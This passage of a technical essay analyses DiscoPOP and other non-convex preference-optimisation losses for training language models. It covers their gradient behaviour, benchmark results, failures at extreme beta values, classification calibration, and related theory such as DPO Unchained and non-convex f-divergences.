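| −5 | −0.25 | 0.829 | −0.51 | −0.56 |
| −2.37 | −0.119 | 0.786 | 0 | −0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.847 | +0.78 | −0.50 |
| 1.44 | 0.072 | 0.878 | 0 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.777 | −0.75 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.607 | −0.61 | −0.38 |

The DiscoPOP loss has a local minimum at ρ ≈ −2.37 and a local maximum at ρ ≈ 1.44. Between them the slope is positive, so gradient descent on a pair's loss lowers its margin. Every pair starts in this range. On the first step, DiscoPOP's gradient points in exactly the opposite direction to DPO's and is about 1.6 times as large. The positive slope at ρ = 0 violates the condition f′(0) < 0 that Tang and colleagues set for preference losses.

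The range where the slope is positive only partly overlaps the range where f is concave, meaning its slope falls, which runs from ρ ≈ −0.3 to ρ ≈ 4.8. The wrong-way push at the start is a failure of monotonicity as well as of convexity, since a non-convex loss, such as the sigmoid loss, need not have a positive slope anywhere. Away from the switch, the slope never exceeds 1 in size, and at large margins the exponential part has nearly the same slope as DPO (−0.050 versus −0.047 at z = 3).

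Lu and colleagues write that DiscoPOP has "negative gradients at the starting point", but according to the formula f′(0) is positive. The vertical axis of their slope plot for β = 0.05 extends to +0.04, which fits the calculated slope with respect to ρ of 0.05 × 0.78 ≈ 0.039. They may have meant the direction of the update.

The DiscoPOP paper also gives the positions of the dip and the hump as values of βρ, but its reported losses don't match the formula at those values. At βρ = −2.37, the formula gives a loss of 2.46, while the paper reports 0.786. At βρ = 1.44, the formula gives 0.24, while the paper reports 0.878. Both reported losses are correct if the positions are values of ρ at β = 0.05. The dip and the hump are then 20 times closer to zero in βρ, which matters for the analysis of noisy labels below.

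### How well it trained at β = 0.05

DiscoPOP produced good models despite starting in the wrong direction. Lu and colleagues tested the best losses from the search on two further tasks with the Gemma model. In the first, AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo chooses between the trained model's answer to a single-turn instruction and an answer from GPT-4 or from the model before preference training. A length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. For the second task, TL;DR, they trained the starting model on about 8,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts and compared its summaries of 694 test posts with ones that humans had preferred.

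The table shows some of the results, with standard errors where the paper gives useful ones. CELL and PADLL are two other losses from the search. The second DPO row is a model that Hugging Face had published, also trained with the DPO loss.

| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval: wins against GPT-4 | AlpacaEval: wins against starting model, length-controlled | TL;DR: wins against human-preferred summary | TL;DR: same, length-controlled |
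|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23 ± 0.97% | 63.34 ± 0.30% | 88.27 ± 1.07% | 82.82% |
| DPO (Hugging Face) | 7.810 | 11.99 ± 1.00% | 59.88 ± 0.41% | – | – |
| Hinge (SLiC) | 7.881 | 10.67 ± 0.94% | 59.67 ± 0.42% | 83.02 ± 1.29% | 63.41% |
| CELL | 7.925 | 10.27 ± 0.93% | 57.48 ± 0.34% | 86.33 ± 1.14% | 73.72% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07 ± 1.04% | 64.14 ± 0.28% | 88.54 ± 1.05% | 76.13% |
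| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21 ± 1.02% | 65.18 ± 0.32% | 87.63 ± 1.10% | 81.88% |

DiscoPOP scores 0.028 points higher than DPO on MT-Bench. The paper reports no error bars for these scores, but the two DPO models differ by 0.078 points, so DiscoPOP's lead is well within the variation between two models trained with the same loss.

On AlpacaEval, DiscoPOP's win rate against GPT-4 is about 2 percentage points higher than DPO's, or 1.4 standard errors if the two measurements are independent. Its lead in length-controlled win rate against the starting model looks more convincing, at 1.8 points or about four standard errors. But these standard errors reflect only variation between test questions, not variation between training runs, and the two DPO models differ by 3.5 points on this measure. On summaries, DiscoPOP and DPO are about level.

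Lu and colleagues also chose DiscoPOP after the tests. It ranked sixth on MT-Bench among the seven losses they list from the search, but they singled it out because it had done consistently well on the held-out tasks and had "unconventional properties". Choosing one of several losses by its test results tends to overstate how good it is. The search score was a poor guide in any case. DBAQL had the highest MT-Bench score, 7.978, but won only 54.4% of its length-controlled comparisons with the starting model, nine percentage points fewer than DPO.

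A third task trained a much smaller model, GPT-2, to continue the openings of IMDb film reviews with positive text, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. At β = 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1, Lu and colleagues found that DiscoPOP earned a higher reward than DPO while staying closer to the reference model. At β = 0.5 and 1, both losses gave lower rewards and moved the policy further from the reference model, although a larger β usually keeps it closer. DiscoPOP still generally earned the higher reward. These figures are averages over ten rounds of text generation, so they too leave out variation between training runs.

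DiscoPOP did worse on one measure, accuracy on held-out preference pairs (the share of pairs with a positive margin). Its accuracy was the lowest of the four losses whose training curves the paper plots (DPO, SLiC, PADLL and DiscoPOP). This is unsurprising given the shape of the loss, because a pair whose margin settles at the bottom of the dip has a negative margin and so counts as an error.

The same result also suggests why the dip did so little harm at β = 0.05. At ρ = −2.37, training has shifted the odds between the two whole answers by a factor of about 11 towards the rejected one, which is a small change for answers with probabilities as low as e^(−40). Lu and colleagues note that the evaluation statistics did not correlate strongly with MT-Bench scores.

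The results therefore support the claim that a loss with a non-convex region, and even a slope in the wrong direction at the start, can train a 7-billion-parameter model about as well as DPO. They are too noisy to show that such a loss works better than DPO.

### Did the non-convexity help?

CELL looks like a natural comparison because it mixes the same two losses in fixed proportions:

f(z) = 0.5·log(1 + e^(−z)) + 0.5·e^(−z).

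CELL is convex because both of its parts are. It scored 0.009 points higher than DiscoPOP on MT-Bench, but DiscoPOP did better on all eight win rates that Lu and colleagues report for AlpacaEval and TL;DR. DiscoPOP led by nearly 8 points in the length-controlled comparison with the starting model.

Comparing DiscoPOP with CELL doesn't isolate convexity, because CELL also gives the exponential loss half the weight at negative margins, where DiscoPOP switches it off. At z = −1, CELL's slope is −1.7 and DiscoPOP's is −0.73. At z = −3, the slopes are −10.5 and −0.95. A few badly misordered pairs can dominate a batch's gradient under CELL, so DiscoPOP's advantage could come entirely from its bounded slope.

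PADLL allows a more useful comparison. It is the logistic loss multiplied by 0.9 when ρ is zero or positive, and by 0.45 when ρ is negative. As a pair's margin rises through zero, its loss jumps from 0.31 to 0.62, and it doesn't fall back to 0.31 until z reaches about 0.88. A convex function on the whole real line must be continuous, so PADLL is non-convex.

PADLL's jump at zero doesn't obstruct training, although on a graph it looks like a worse barrier than DiscoPOP's dip. Automatic differentiation treats the multiplier as a constant on each side of zero, so the computed gradient omits the jump. The slope is −0.9σ(−z) on the right and −0.45σ(−z) on the left. Both are negative, so every update on a pair's own loss raises that pair's margin. PADLL did about as well as DiscoPOP on AlpacaEval and on most of the TL;DR measures, so the dip is probably not the source of DiscoPOP's good results.

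PADLL and DiscoPOP weight pairs with margins near zero similarly. PADLL halves the weight of any pair with a negative margin. DiscoPOP switches to an exponential loss whose slope at zero is twice that of the logistic loss. The table compares slope magnitudes just outside DiscoPOP's dip, at β = 0.05.

| Loss | Weight at ρ = 4 | Weight at ρ = −4 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoPOP | 0.73 | 0.41 | 1.8 |
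| PADLL | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.6 |
| DPO | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| CELL | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.7 |

Both DiscoPOP and PADLL give pairs with slightly positive margins nearly twice the weight of pairs with slightly negative ones. A convex loss that slopes downward at both margins can't do this, because it gives the negative-margin pair at least as much weight. If this weighting explains the good scores, non-convexity helped through the sizes of the slopes, and a local minimum wasn't needed.

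That remains a conjecture, since it rests on two losses out of seven and a few training runs. It could be tested by lowering DiscoPOP's exponential loss by 1 − log 2, about 0.31, so that the two components meet at z = 0. The slope is then negative everywhere, which removes the dip, but it still steepens from −0.52 at ρ = −4 to −0.84 at ρ = 4, so the loss stays non-convex. If this version matched DiscoPOP over several training runs, the dip would be irrelevant, whereas a worse result would mean that the dip helps.

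### How pairs get out of the dip

If a pair's margin responded only to its own loss and the steps were very small, the margin would fall from ρ = 0 to ρ = −2.37 and stay there. Most pairs evidently don't follow this path, since 92% of training pairs in the IMDb analysis ended above the hump. Pairs can get past the hump in at least two ways.

Large steps are the simplest. Consider one pair whose margin changes at each step by −ηf′(z), where η is a step size. With η = 1 and β = 0.05, the formula gives this sequence for ρ:

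0 → −15.7 → −2.0 → −5.7 → +5.1.

The first step moves the pair far in the wrong direction, past the dip. The slope there has the right sign, and after some bouncing the pair lands beyond the hump at ρ = 1.44, where its own slope keeps increasing ρ. With η = 0.5, the pair bounces around indefinitely and never passes the hump, because a jump from the left side of the dip reaches ρ ≈ 0.2 at most.

A step of several units in ρ can come from small changes to each token's log-probability. The bottom of the dip and the hump are 3.8 units apart. In a 200-token answer, changing each token's log-probability by about 0.02 covers that distance. Adam's momentum and random batches add to the movement.

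Pairs can also push each other out, because each pair's slope moves the other pairs' margins through the tangent kernel K. A negative entry in K turns one pair's wrong-way slope into a push in the right direction for another. Take two pairs with

K = [[1, −2], [−2, 5]].

Both pairs start with a slope of +0.78. The first margin then changes at a rate of −½(0.78 − 2 × 0.78) = +0.39, although the pair's own slope alone would lower it. The second changes at a rate of −½(−2 × 0.78 + 5 × 0.78) ≈ −1.18.

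With only these two pairs, the first pair rises to a peak at ρ ≈ 0.5 and then sinks back. The second pair's slope shrinks as it nears the bottom of the dip, which weakens the upward push on the first pair.

More pairs can make the push strong enough. This K belongs to a model in which one pair has margin w₁ and the other has margin w₂ − 2w₁, as in the earlier example with eleven pairs. With ten pairs of the first kind and one of the second, the ten margins fall together, and at first the eleventh rises by almost two units for every unit they fall. The eleventh passes the hump when the ten are at about ρ = −0.8, and the slope of its own loss then keeps raising it without limit. The ten stay at the bottom of the dip. The average loss falls throughout, but only one of the eleven pairs ends up with the right sign.

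So even with tiny steps, whether a pair escapes depends on which other pairs the model trains on. Under logistic loss, the same eleven pairs all end with positive margins.

### The failures at low and high β

On IMDb, Lu and colleagues trained with nine values of β, from 0.01 to 5. DiscoPOP failed at the lowest value and the two highest, and the failure at the lowest value looks quite different from the other two.

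The dip has a fixed width in z, so its width in ρ is inversely proportional to β:

| β | Bottom of the dip (ρ) | Hump (ρ) | Outcome on IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −11.9 | 7.2 | Stuck generating mostly negative reviews |
| 0.025 | −4.7 | 2.9 | Converged |
| 0.05 | −2.4 | 1.4 | Converged |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.07 | Converged |
| 2.5 | −0.05 | 0.03 | Collapsed to NaN |
| 5 | −0.02 | 0.01 | Collapsed to NaN |

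At β = 0.01, the model earned a reward of about 0.15, while the plotted runs that converged earned between 0.86 and 0.98. Lu and colleagues suggest that training got stuck in the local minimum at negative ρ, and the calculated shape of the loss supports this explanation.

Lowering β makes the dip harder to leave because it widens the dip in ρ and shrinks the slope of the loss with respect to ρ. Under plain gradient descent, the step in z is proportional to β², so going from β = 0.05 to 0.01 makes each step 25 times smaller relative to the dip. Adam largely cancels the change in gradient size, so its steps are only about five times smaller. Jumps that move pairs out of the dip at β = 0.05 may therefore be too small to do so at β = 0.01.

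The dip also does more harm at low β. At ρ = −11.9, training has shifted the odds in a pair towards the rejected answer by a factor of about 140,000, compared with 11 at β = 0.05. The rejected completions in this dataset are more negative than the chosen ones, so a model with most of its pairs at the bottom of the dip should write negative reviews.

Non-convexity alone would not cause this failure. The sigmoid loss, for example, is non-convex but could not drive an isolated pair to a negative margin. Requiring the loss to be either monotone or convex with f′(0) < 0 would rule out the dip.

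At β = 2.5 and 5, the dip is so narrow that an ordinary update crosses it. In training at these values, the loss spiked, then the software reported a loss of 0 and the model's outputs became NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). Lu and colleagues suggest that a large gradient in the non-convex part may be responsible and that gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, might fix the problem.

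The formula gives this explanation little support. In the concave stretch, the slope stays between −0.75 and +0.82. At β = 5, that is at most 4.1 in magnitude with respect to ρ, while DPO's slope approaches 5 on badly misordered pairs. The slope does change unusually fast in this stretch, with a second derivative that reaches about 13 in magnitude, some 50 times DPO's maximum. That could make training jumpy, but a bounded slope does not by itself produce NaN.

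Evaluating the formula on a computer could produce NaN. At very negative margins, the exponential loss should contribute almost nothing, because its weight σ(z/τ) shrinks much faster than e^(−z) grows. But the code calculates e^(−z) before multiplying it by the weight. The largest number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so e^(−z) overflows to infinity when z falls below about −88.7. By then the weight has already been rounded to zero, and infinity times zero is NaN. A single such pair makes the average loss of its batch NaN, and the next update spreads the NaN to the model's parameters.

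This account fits the range of β at which training collapsed. For an overflow, ρ must fall to −17.7 at β = 5, −35.5 at β = 2.5, −88.7 at β = 1, and about −1,774 at β = 0.05, which is very unlikely in practice. The spike in the loss also fits. The loss on a badly misordered pair is close to −z, so a high average loss means that some margins are very negative. The reported loss of 0 is probably an artefact of how the software logs NaN, because the true loss approaches 0 only when every margin grows without limit.

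The overflow explanation is untested, and it does not account for why the margins fell so far. The rapidly changing slope might have started the spike, and the overflow might then have prevented recovery. The overflow threshold depends on the number format, which the description of the IMDb runs does not state. The Gemma runs used bfloat16, which covers nearly the same range as 32-bit numbers, but the older 16-bit format overflows at z ≈ −11.1.

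Clipping cannot repair a gradient that is already NaN, so if overflow is the cause, clipping helps only if it keeps the margins from falling far enough to cause it. To distinguish between the two explanations, one could cap the exponent inside e^(−z) at 50, say, which would prevent the overflow and leave the loss almost exactly the same everywhere. If the collapse went away, non-convexity would not be the cause. Running DPO at β = 2.5 and 5 would be a control, since the paper's plotted comparison stops at β = 1. Both experiments would be quick to run because Lu and colleagues have published a script for the IMDb task, and each run took about half an hour on four GPUs.

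The failures have received less attention than the successes. Sakana AI, the company behind the work, announced that the loss was "not convex!" and had many nice properties across various hyperparameters, but did not mention the β values at which it failed. TRL, a widely used library for preference training, has since added DiscoPOP as an option. Its documentation page, *dpo trainer*, gives a default β of 0.1, which is within the range where the IMDb runs converged.

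### Does the dip catch noisy labels?

Lu and colleagues also suggest that the dip may be useful, because the local minimum might catch pairs with wrong or doubtful labels, so that the model doesn't fit them. The loss is still associated with noisy data. Lu and his co-author Robert Lange discussed their work on the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in March 2025, and the episode listing, Metacast's *Sakana AI* (2025), titles one chapter "DiscoPOP: Non-convex loss function for noisy data".

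On the IMDb task, 1.35% of the pairs lay between the bottom of the dip and the hump after training. Lu and colleagues used scores from a separate sentiment model to measure how much the two completions in each pair differed. The average absolute difference in score was 3.90 for pairs outside this region and 0.98 for pairs inside it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 1.13 for the latter. They conclude that the pairs inside it are the hardest to tell apart and probably have the noisiest labels.

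The finer breakdown weakens this conclusion. It divides the other pairs into those below the dip, 6.22% of the total, and those above the hump, 92.43%. As printed, the average difference is 4.09 for the pairs below and 1.14 for those above. These two figures must be the wrong way round, because the overall average would then be 1.32, whereas the paper gives 3.861. Swapping them gives

0.0135 × 0.981 + 0.0622 × 1.141 + 0.9243 × 4.086 = 3.861.

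With the figures swapped, the pairs below the dip are nearly as hard to tell apart as the pairs in it (1.14 against 0.98, p = 4.29%). The large contrast is between pairs the model learned with a clearly positive margin and pairs it didn't. Almost any preference loss should produce that contrast, since completions of similar sentiment are harder to rank. The paper reports no such breakdown for a model trained with DPO, so it gives no evidence that the dip selects these pairs.

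It is also unclear which pairs the analysis counted. The paper gives the interval as −2.37 to 1.44 in βρ, but those are the dip's limits in ρ when β = 0.05. If Lu and colleagues sorted the pairs by βρ, their interval was 20 times as wide as the dip at that β, and many of the pairs in it were far from the local minimum.

A small difference in score also does not mean that a label is wrong. The analysis uses the absolute difference, which is the same whether the chosen completion scored higher or lower than the rejected one. Counting the pairs in which the rejected completion scored higher would be a more direct check for wrong labels. A stronger test would be to flip a known share of the labels before training, then check whether the flipped pairs fall in the dip and whether they do so more often than under DPO.

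The shape of the loss gives a further reason for doubt. Every pair, correctly labelled or not, starts between the bottom of the dip and the hump, and at first its own loss pushes it towards the bottom. A correctly labelled pair escapes only if a large step or the influence of other pairs carries it over the hump. Mislabelled pairs may well escape less often, because the rest of the data pulls them the other way. But at β = 0.01 the model ended up writing mostly negative reviews, which suggests that the dip had caught many correctly labelled pairs.

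## Can a non-convex loss still have the right ranking as its minimum?

DiscoPOP's dip affects how pairs move during training. It is a separate question whether the loss would rank answers correctly if training could minimise it perfectly. Statisticians developed a test for this in classification, and it applies to both convex and non-convex losses.

### Classification calibration

Raters disagree, so the same two answers can appear in the data both ways round. Suppose a fraction η of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and let z be A's margin over B. The loss is f(z) when a rater picks A and f(−z) when a rater picks B, so the average loss on the pair is

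C(z) = ηf(z) + (1 − η)f(−z).

This average is called the conditional risk. If η is above ½, most raters prefer A, so C should be lowest at a positive margin. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) formalizes this. Let H be the lowest value of C over all margins, and H⁻ the lowest value over margins of the wrong sign, counting zero as wrong. The loss f is classification-calibrated if H⁻ > H for every η other than ½.

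For the exponential loss, the margin ½ log(η/(1 − η)) minimizes the expected loss, giving H = 2√(η(1 − η)). If the margin is zero or has the wrong sign, the lowest expected loss is H⁻ = 1, at z = 0. With η = 0.7, H is about 0.917, which is lower than H⁻.

Bartlett and colleagues showed that a convex f is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and f′(0) < 0, which is also the slope condition that GPO imposes. The condition works because the slope of C at zero is (2η − 1)f′(0), which is negative when η > ½ and f′(0) < 0. C is also convex, so it slopes downwards at least as steeply at every negative margin. C is therefore higher at every negative margin than at zero, and lower at a small positive margin.

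Differentiability at zero matters because a kink there can keep the minimum at z = 0. For example, moving the hinge loss's corner from z = 1 to z = 0 gives f(z) = max(0, −z). Then C(z) is (1 − η)z at positive margins and η|z| at negative ones, so z = 0 is a minimiser whatever the raters prefer.

### Why the slope at zero is not enough without convexity

For a non-convex loss, the slope of C at zero is still (2η − 1)f′(0), but C can reach a lower value elsewhere. The loss f(z) = (z − 1)²(z + 2)² has a slope of −4 at zero, so it passes the slope test. But it is zero at both z = 1 and z = −2, so a pair that all raters rank the same way can reach the lowest possible loss with a margin of the wrong sign. The loss is therefore not calibrated.

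Monotonicity can take the place of convexity here. For any f,

C(z) − C(−z) = (2η − 1)[f(z) − f(−z)].

If f never increases and f′(0) < 0, then f(z) < f(−z) for every positive z. When η > ½, every negative margin therefore has a higher expected loss than the positive margin of the same size, and zero has a higher expected loss than a small positive margin. So a continuous monotone loss with f′(0) < 0 is calibrated whether or not it is convex. This covers the sigmoid, ramp and Savage losses, and it supplies the missing proof of Tang and colleagues' claim about the Savage loss. A loss with f′(0) < 0 can fail calibration only if it is neither convex nor monotone.

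### DiscoPOP's minimum

DiscoPOP is neither convex nor monotone, and its slope at zero is +0.78, so the only way to settle the matter is to apply the definition. Away from the switch near zero, the loss is exponential at positive margins and logistic at negative ones. For a clearly positive z this gives

C(z) ≈ ηe^(−z) + (1 − η)·log(1 + e^z).

With u = e^(−z), the slope is zero when u(1 + u) = (1 − η)/η. For example, η = 0.75 gives u = 0.264 and z = 1.33. The table compares the best positive margin with the best negative margin, using the full formula where the switch matters.

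| η | Best positive margin | C there | Best negative margin | C there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.790 | −0.48 | 0.790 |
| 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.769 | −0.35 | 0.803 |
| 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.738 | −0.25 | 0.808 |
| 0.75 | 1.33 | 0.590 | −0.15 | 0.804 |
| 0.90 | 2.29 | 0.330 | −0.13 | 0.794 |

For every η above ½, including values between those in the table, C is lowest at a positive margin. Beyond z ≈ 0.21, f(z) is lower than f(−z), so any margin below −0.21 has a higher C than the positive margin of the same size. The remaining margins, from −0.21 to 0, all have a higher C than z = 0.48. At a fixed margin C is linear in η, so it is enough to compare them at η = ½ and η = 1. At η = ½, C stays above 0.80 on this interval, compared with 0.79 at z = 0.48. At η = 1, it stays above 0.78, compared with 0.62. Evaluating the formula on a fine grid of margins is enough to check these bounds. Swapping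 the two answers extends the result to η below ½, where the best margin is negative.

DiscoPOP is therefore calibrated, even though its slope at zero would disqualify any convex loss.

DiscoPOP behaves oddly on evenly split pairs. At η = ½ the equation becomes u(1 + u) = 1, so u = 0.618 and the minima are at z = ±0.48. C is higher at z = 0, where it equals 0.847. At β = 0.05, a margin of 0.48 means that the policy has shifted the odds between the two answers by a factor of about 15,000. C is therefore lower when the policy shifts the odds that far, in either direction, than when it leaves them alone. The best margin is never zero, which would represent indifference, but jumps from −0.48 to +0.48 as η passes ½.

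When preferences for a pair are evenly split (η = ½), a convex loss always has a minimiser at a margin of zero, because convexity makes ½[f(z) + f(−z)] at least f(0). The non-convex Savage loss also has its minimum at zero, and only there. The sigmoid and ramp losses, which are also non-convex, give every margin the same average loss of ½.

The jump does have one theoretical benefit. Bartlett and colleagues showed how to use the gap between H⁻ and H to convert a bound on the loss into a bound on the error rate. To guarantee an error rate within 10 percentage points of the best achievable, the average logistic loss has to be within about 0.005 of its lowest possible value, while the average DiscoPOP loss only has to be within 0.034. DiscoPOP's threshold is looser because its optimal margin jumps to one side even for near-ties, so ranking them wrongly raises the loss more.

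Calibration describes global minima, but training starts at z = 0 and follows the local slope. If the loss is convex, the slope at zero is enough to determine which side the global minimum is on. Without convexity, training can reach the wrong ranking under a calibrated loss or the right one under an uncalibrated loss. For example, suppose all raters rank a single pair the same way and the model trains on it with very small steps. Under DiscoPOP, which is calibrated, the pair's margin moves from 0 to −0.12 and stops, leaving the pair ranked incorrectly. Under the uncalibrated loss (z − 1)²(z + 2)², the margin moves from 0 to 1, which ranks the pair correctly.

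### From pairs to better policies

Calibration deals with one pair at a time, whereas a language model has to rank many answers at once. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, connected the two. They call a learned reward rank-preserving if, whenever one answer has a higher true reward than another, it also has a higher learned reward. Their argument uses three assumptions:

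- An answer wins more than half of its comparisons with another exactly when its true reward is higher.
- Every pair of answers has some chance of appearing in the data.
- At least two answers differ in true reward, and the reference model gives every answer a positive probability.

They conclude from the first two assumptions that minimising the average of any calibrated loss gives a rank-preserving reward. Calibration gives each margin the sign that most raters would choose, and by the first assumption this is also the sign of the true reward difference.

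They then show that a rank-preserving reward leads to a policy with a higher expected true reward than the reference model. For methods like DPO, the proof is short. Let W = π/π_ref be the factor by which the policy has changed an answer's probability. Its average under the reference model is 1, so

E_π[r] − E_ref[r] = Cov(r, W),

where r is the true reward and the covariance is taken under the reference model. If one draws two answers independently from the reference model, the covariance is half the expected value of (r₁ − r₂)(W₁ − W₂). The implicit reward is β log W, so when it is rank-preserving, an answer with a higher r also has a higher W. The product is then never negative, and it is sometimes positive because not all answers are equally good. The improvement can be small, though, since the theorem doesn't say how much better the policy gets.

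Going from pairs to a single reward function requires more than the three assumptions. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, where A beats each of B and C in 51% of comparisons and B beats C in 99%. This satisfies the first assumption. Suppose also that only 1% of the comparisons are between A and B, and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. The logistic loss is calibrated and convex, but the reward that minimises it puts B about 3.8 above A, because almost all the comparisons involve C, and B beats C far more often than A does.

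A's margin over C must equal A's margin over B plus B's margin over C, so a reward function may be unable to give every pair its best margin at once. When it can, minimizing the loss preserves the ranking. The logistic loss meets this condition if raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, but the percentages above violate that model. The sigmoid and ramp losses need only large margins with the right sign. Scaling up any correctly ordered rewards provides these, so the first assumption is enough for them. These two non-convex losses therefore have a stronger ranking guarantee than DPO's logistic loss.

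DiscoPOP lacks that guarantee. Suppose raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The best DiscoPOP margin is 1.25 for each neighbouring pair and 2.11 for the outer pair, but the outer margin must equal the sum of the other two, which is 2.50. Calibration alone therefore doesn't prove that DiscoPOP's minimum ranks all answers correctly.

### Recovering the order but not the size

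A loss may get the order of rewards right and still lose their size. For a symmetric loss, f(z) + f(−z) is a constant K, so

C(z) = (1 − η)K + (2η − 1)f(z).

The best margin then depends only on whether η is above or below ½, so a pair on which 51% of raters agree gets the same target as one on which 99% agree. Nishimori and colleagues note that no symmetric loss can recover the size of rewards, whereas the logistic, squared and exponential losses can.

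| Loss | Convex? | Best margin, η = 0.5 | η = 0.6 | η = 0.9 | Recovers size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | Yes | 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | Yes |
| Squared | Yes | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Exponential | Yes | 0 | 0.20 | 1.10 | Yes |
| Hinge | Yes | Any from −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Savage | No | 0 | 0.41 | 2.20 | Yes |
| Sigmoid | No | Any | As large as possible | As large as possible | No |
| Ramp | No | Any | Any from 1 up | Any from 1 up | No |

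Convexity does not determine whether a loss recovers the size of a preference. The hinge loss is convex but does not recover it, while the non-convex Savage loss has the same optimal margins as the logistic loss. If p = σ(z) is the predicted probability that A wins, the Savage loss is (1 − p)² when A wins and p² when A loses. If η is the true probability that A wins, the expected loss is η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p², which is lowest at p = η, as it is for the logistic loss.

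In RLHF, the size of reward differences determines how far the policy should move from the reference model. In direct methods, the margin that minimizes the loss determines this. For a pair with a 60–40 split and β = 0.1, the logistic loss is lowest at ρ = 4.1. The sigmoid loss keeps falling as ρ grows, for any β. If training could reach its minimum, the policy would put all its probability on the best answer, even if raters only slightly preferred it. In practice, something other than the loss has to limit the margin, such as a cap on the number of training steps.

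### Deriving DPO without convexity

Calibration tests a loss after someone has chosen it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, asked instead which losses a derivation like DPO's can produce. They generalised each of its three steps:

- In the RLHF objective, they replaced the KL divergence with any Bregman divergence, a broad family of distance-like measures. The awkward normalising term still cancels.
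- In place of the Bradley-Terry model, they set the probability that A beats B to F(u_A − u_B), where u is an answer's utility and F is any strictly increasing function with F(z) + F(−z) ≤ 1. The sum can be below 1 because raters may decline to choose.
- In place of the logarithmic loss on that probability, they allowed any strictly proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only when the predicted probability equals the true one.

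A proper loss for a yes-or-no outcome has two parts, ℓ₁(p) if the event happens and ℓ₀(p) if it doesn't, where p is the predicted probability. Their main theorem shows how to construct a strictly proper loss with ψ(z) = ℓ₀(F(z)) for any strictly increasing function ψ and any strictly increasing F with values between 0 and 1. The preference loss is f(z) = ψ(−z), so it must be strictly decreasing but need not be convex.

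DPO's loss is convex because its derivation makes F the inverse of ℓ₀(p) − ℓ₁(p), where ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ are the two parts of the proper loss. With this choice of F, ψ is always convex. For squared error on the probability, ℓ₀(p) = p² and ℓ₁(p) = (1 − p)², so F is the straight line (1 + z)/2. This gives f(z) = (1 − z)²/4 between z = −1 and z = 1, which is IPO's squared loss up to a constant factor. If F is the sigmoid function instead, the same proper loss gives the non-convex Savage loss.

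The theorem still requires a strictly monotone loss, which excludes DiscoPOP, which rises near zero, and the full squared loss, which rises past z = 1. As stated, it also excludes the hinge and ramp losses, which have flat stretches. Zhou and colleagues consider it reasonable to exclude non-monotone losses because they have long been known to cause trouble in supervised learning. The 2026 conference version of *DPO Unchained* adds "and Its Loss' Convexity is Dispensable" to the title.

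The theorem derives a preference loss from a proper loss, but it does not guarantee that the preference loss's minimum recovers the raters' probabilities. It covers the sigmoid loss, which is strictly decreasing. With F = σ, the construction gives ℓ₀(p) = p and ℓ₁(p) = p − log p, which form a strictly proper pair. But preference training never uses ℓ₁. It applies ψ(−z) when A wins and ψ(z) when B wins, and both come from ℓ₀. For DPO, this training objective matches the proper loss because ℓ₁(p) = ℓ₀(1 − p). The two do not match for the sigmoid loss, which is why its minimum fails to recover the raters' probabilities. The theorem therefore shows that a non-convex loss can have a principled derivation, but what its minimum recovers has to be worked out separately.

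Zhou and colleagues also ran what they call a toy experiment. They took the exponential loss and bent it over at negative margins:

f(z) = e^(−z) for z ≥ log(2/a), and a − (a²/4)e^z below that.

The bent loss is non-convex, never exceeds a, and has a slope no steeper than a/2. They trained the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on it for 200 steps of 8 pairs each, and had a Gemini model compare its AlpacaEval answers with those of a model trained on the plain exponential loss. Averaged over two runs, the answers from the model trained on the bent loss won 53.0% of comparisons at a = 3, 54.5% at a = 6 and 44.6% at a = 10.

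These results are weak evidence about convexity, because the bent loss also has a bounded slope, which the exponential loss lacks, and either property could explain a win. The result at a = 10 also suggests that the win rates are very noisy. The a = 10 loss is the closest of the three to the exponential loss, and identical to it at every margin above −1.6, yet its win rate is the furthest from 50%.

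### Non-convex f-divergences

Earlier work required the generator g of the f-divergence in f-DPO to be convex. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows that it need not be. This result concerns a different function from the preference loss, which is still convex in the margin.

The generator determines the margin. If t = π/π_ref is an answer's probability ratio, then at the optimum of the RLHF objective an answer's reward is βg′(t) plus a constant. The constant cancels in the difference, which leaves

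margin = β[g′(t_chosen) − g′(t_rejected)].

For the KL divergence, g′(t) = log t + 1, and the margin is the usual βρ. The derivation works only if the optimum gives every answer some probability. Pipano and colleagues proved that, for a smooth g whose slope has a limit at zero, this happens exactly when g′(t) goes to −∞ as t goes to 0, whether or not g is convex. Under that condition, slightly raising the probability of an answer that has almost none always improves the objective, whatever the answer's reward.

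Their second condition concerns displacement, the tendency of DPO to lower the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected answer. They showed that the f-DPO loss stays the same if the divergence penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. With that weaker penalty, if some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, the optimum can lower the probability of every answer in the dataset to at most c times its reference probability, where c is the point at which g is lowest (about 0.37 for the KL divergence). They proved that preventing displacement requires c to be at least 1, but left open whether that is enough.

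Their own method, SquaredPO, uses g(t) = (log t)²/2, which is lowest at t = 1, convex up to t = e (about 2.7) and concave beyond that. An answer's implicit reward is then β(log t)/t, up to a constant. This reward peaks at t = e, so once a chosen answer is more than 2.7 times as likely as it is under the reference model, the loss pushes its probability back down. The margin also depends on the two ratios separately, not just on ρ, so results from SquaredPO don't show what happens when f(βρ) is non-convex.

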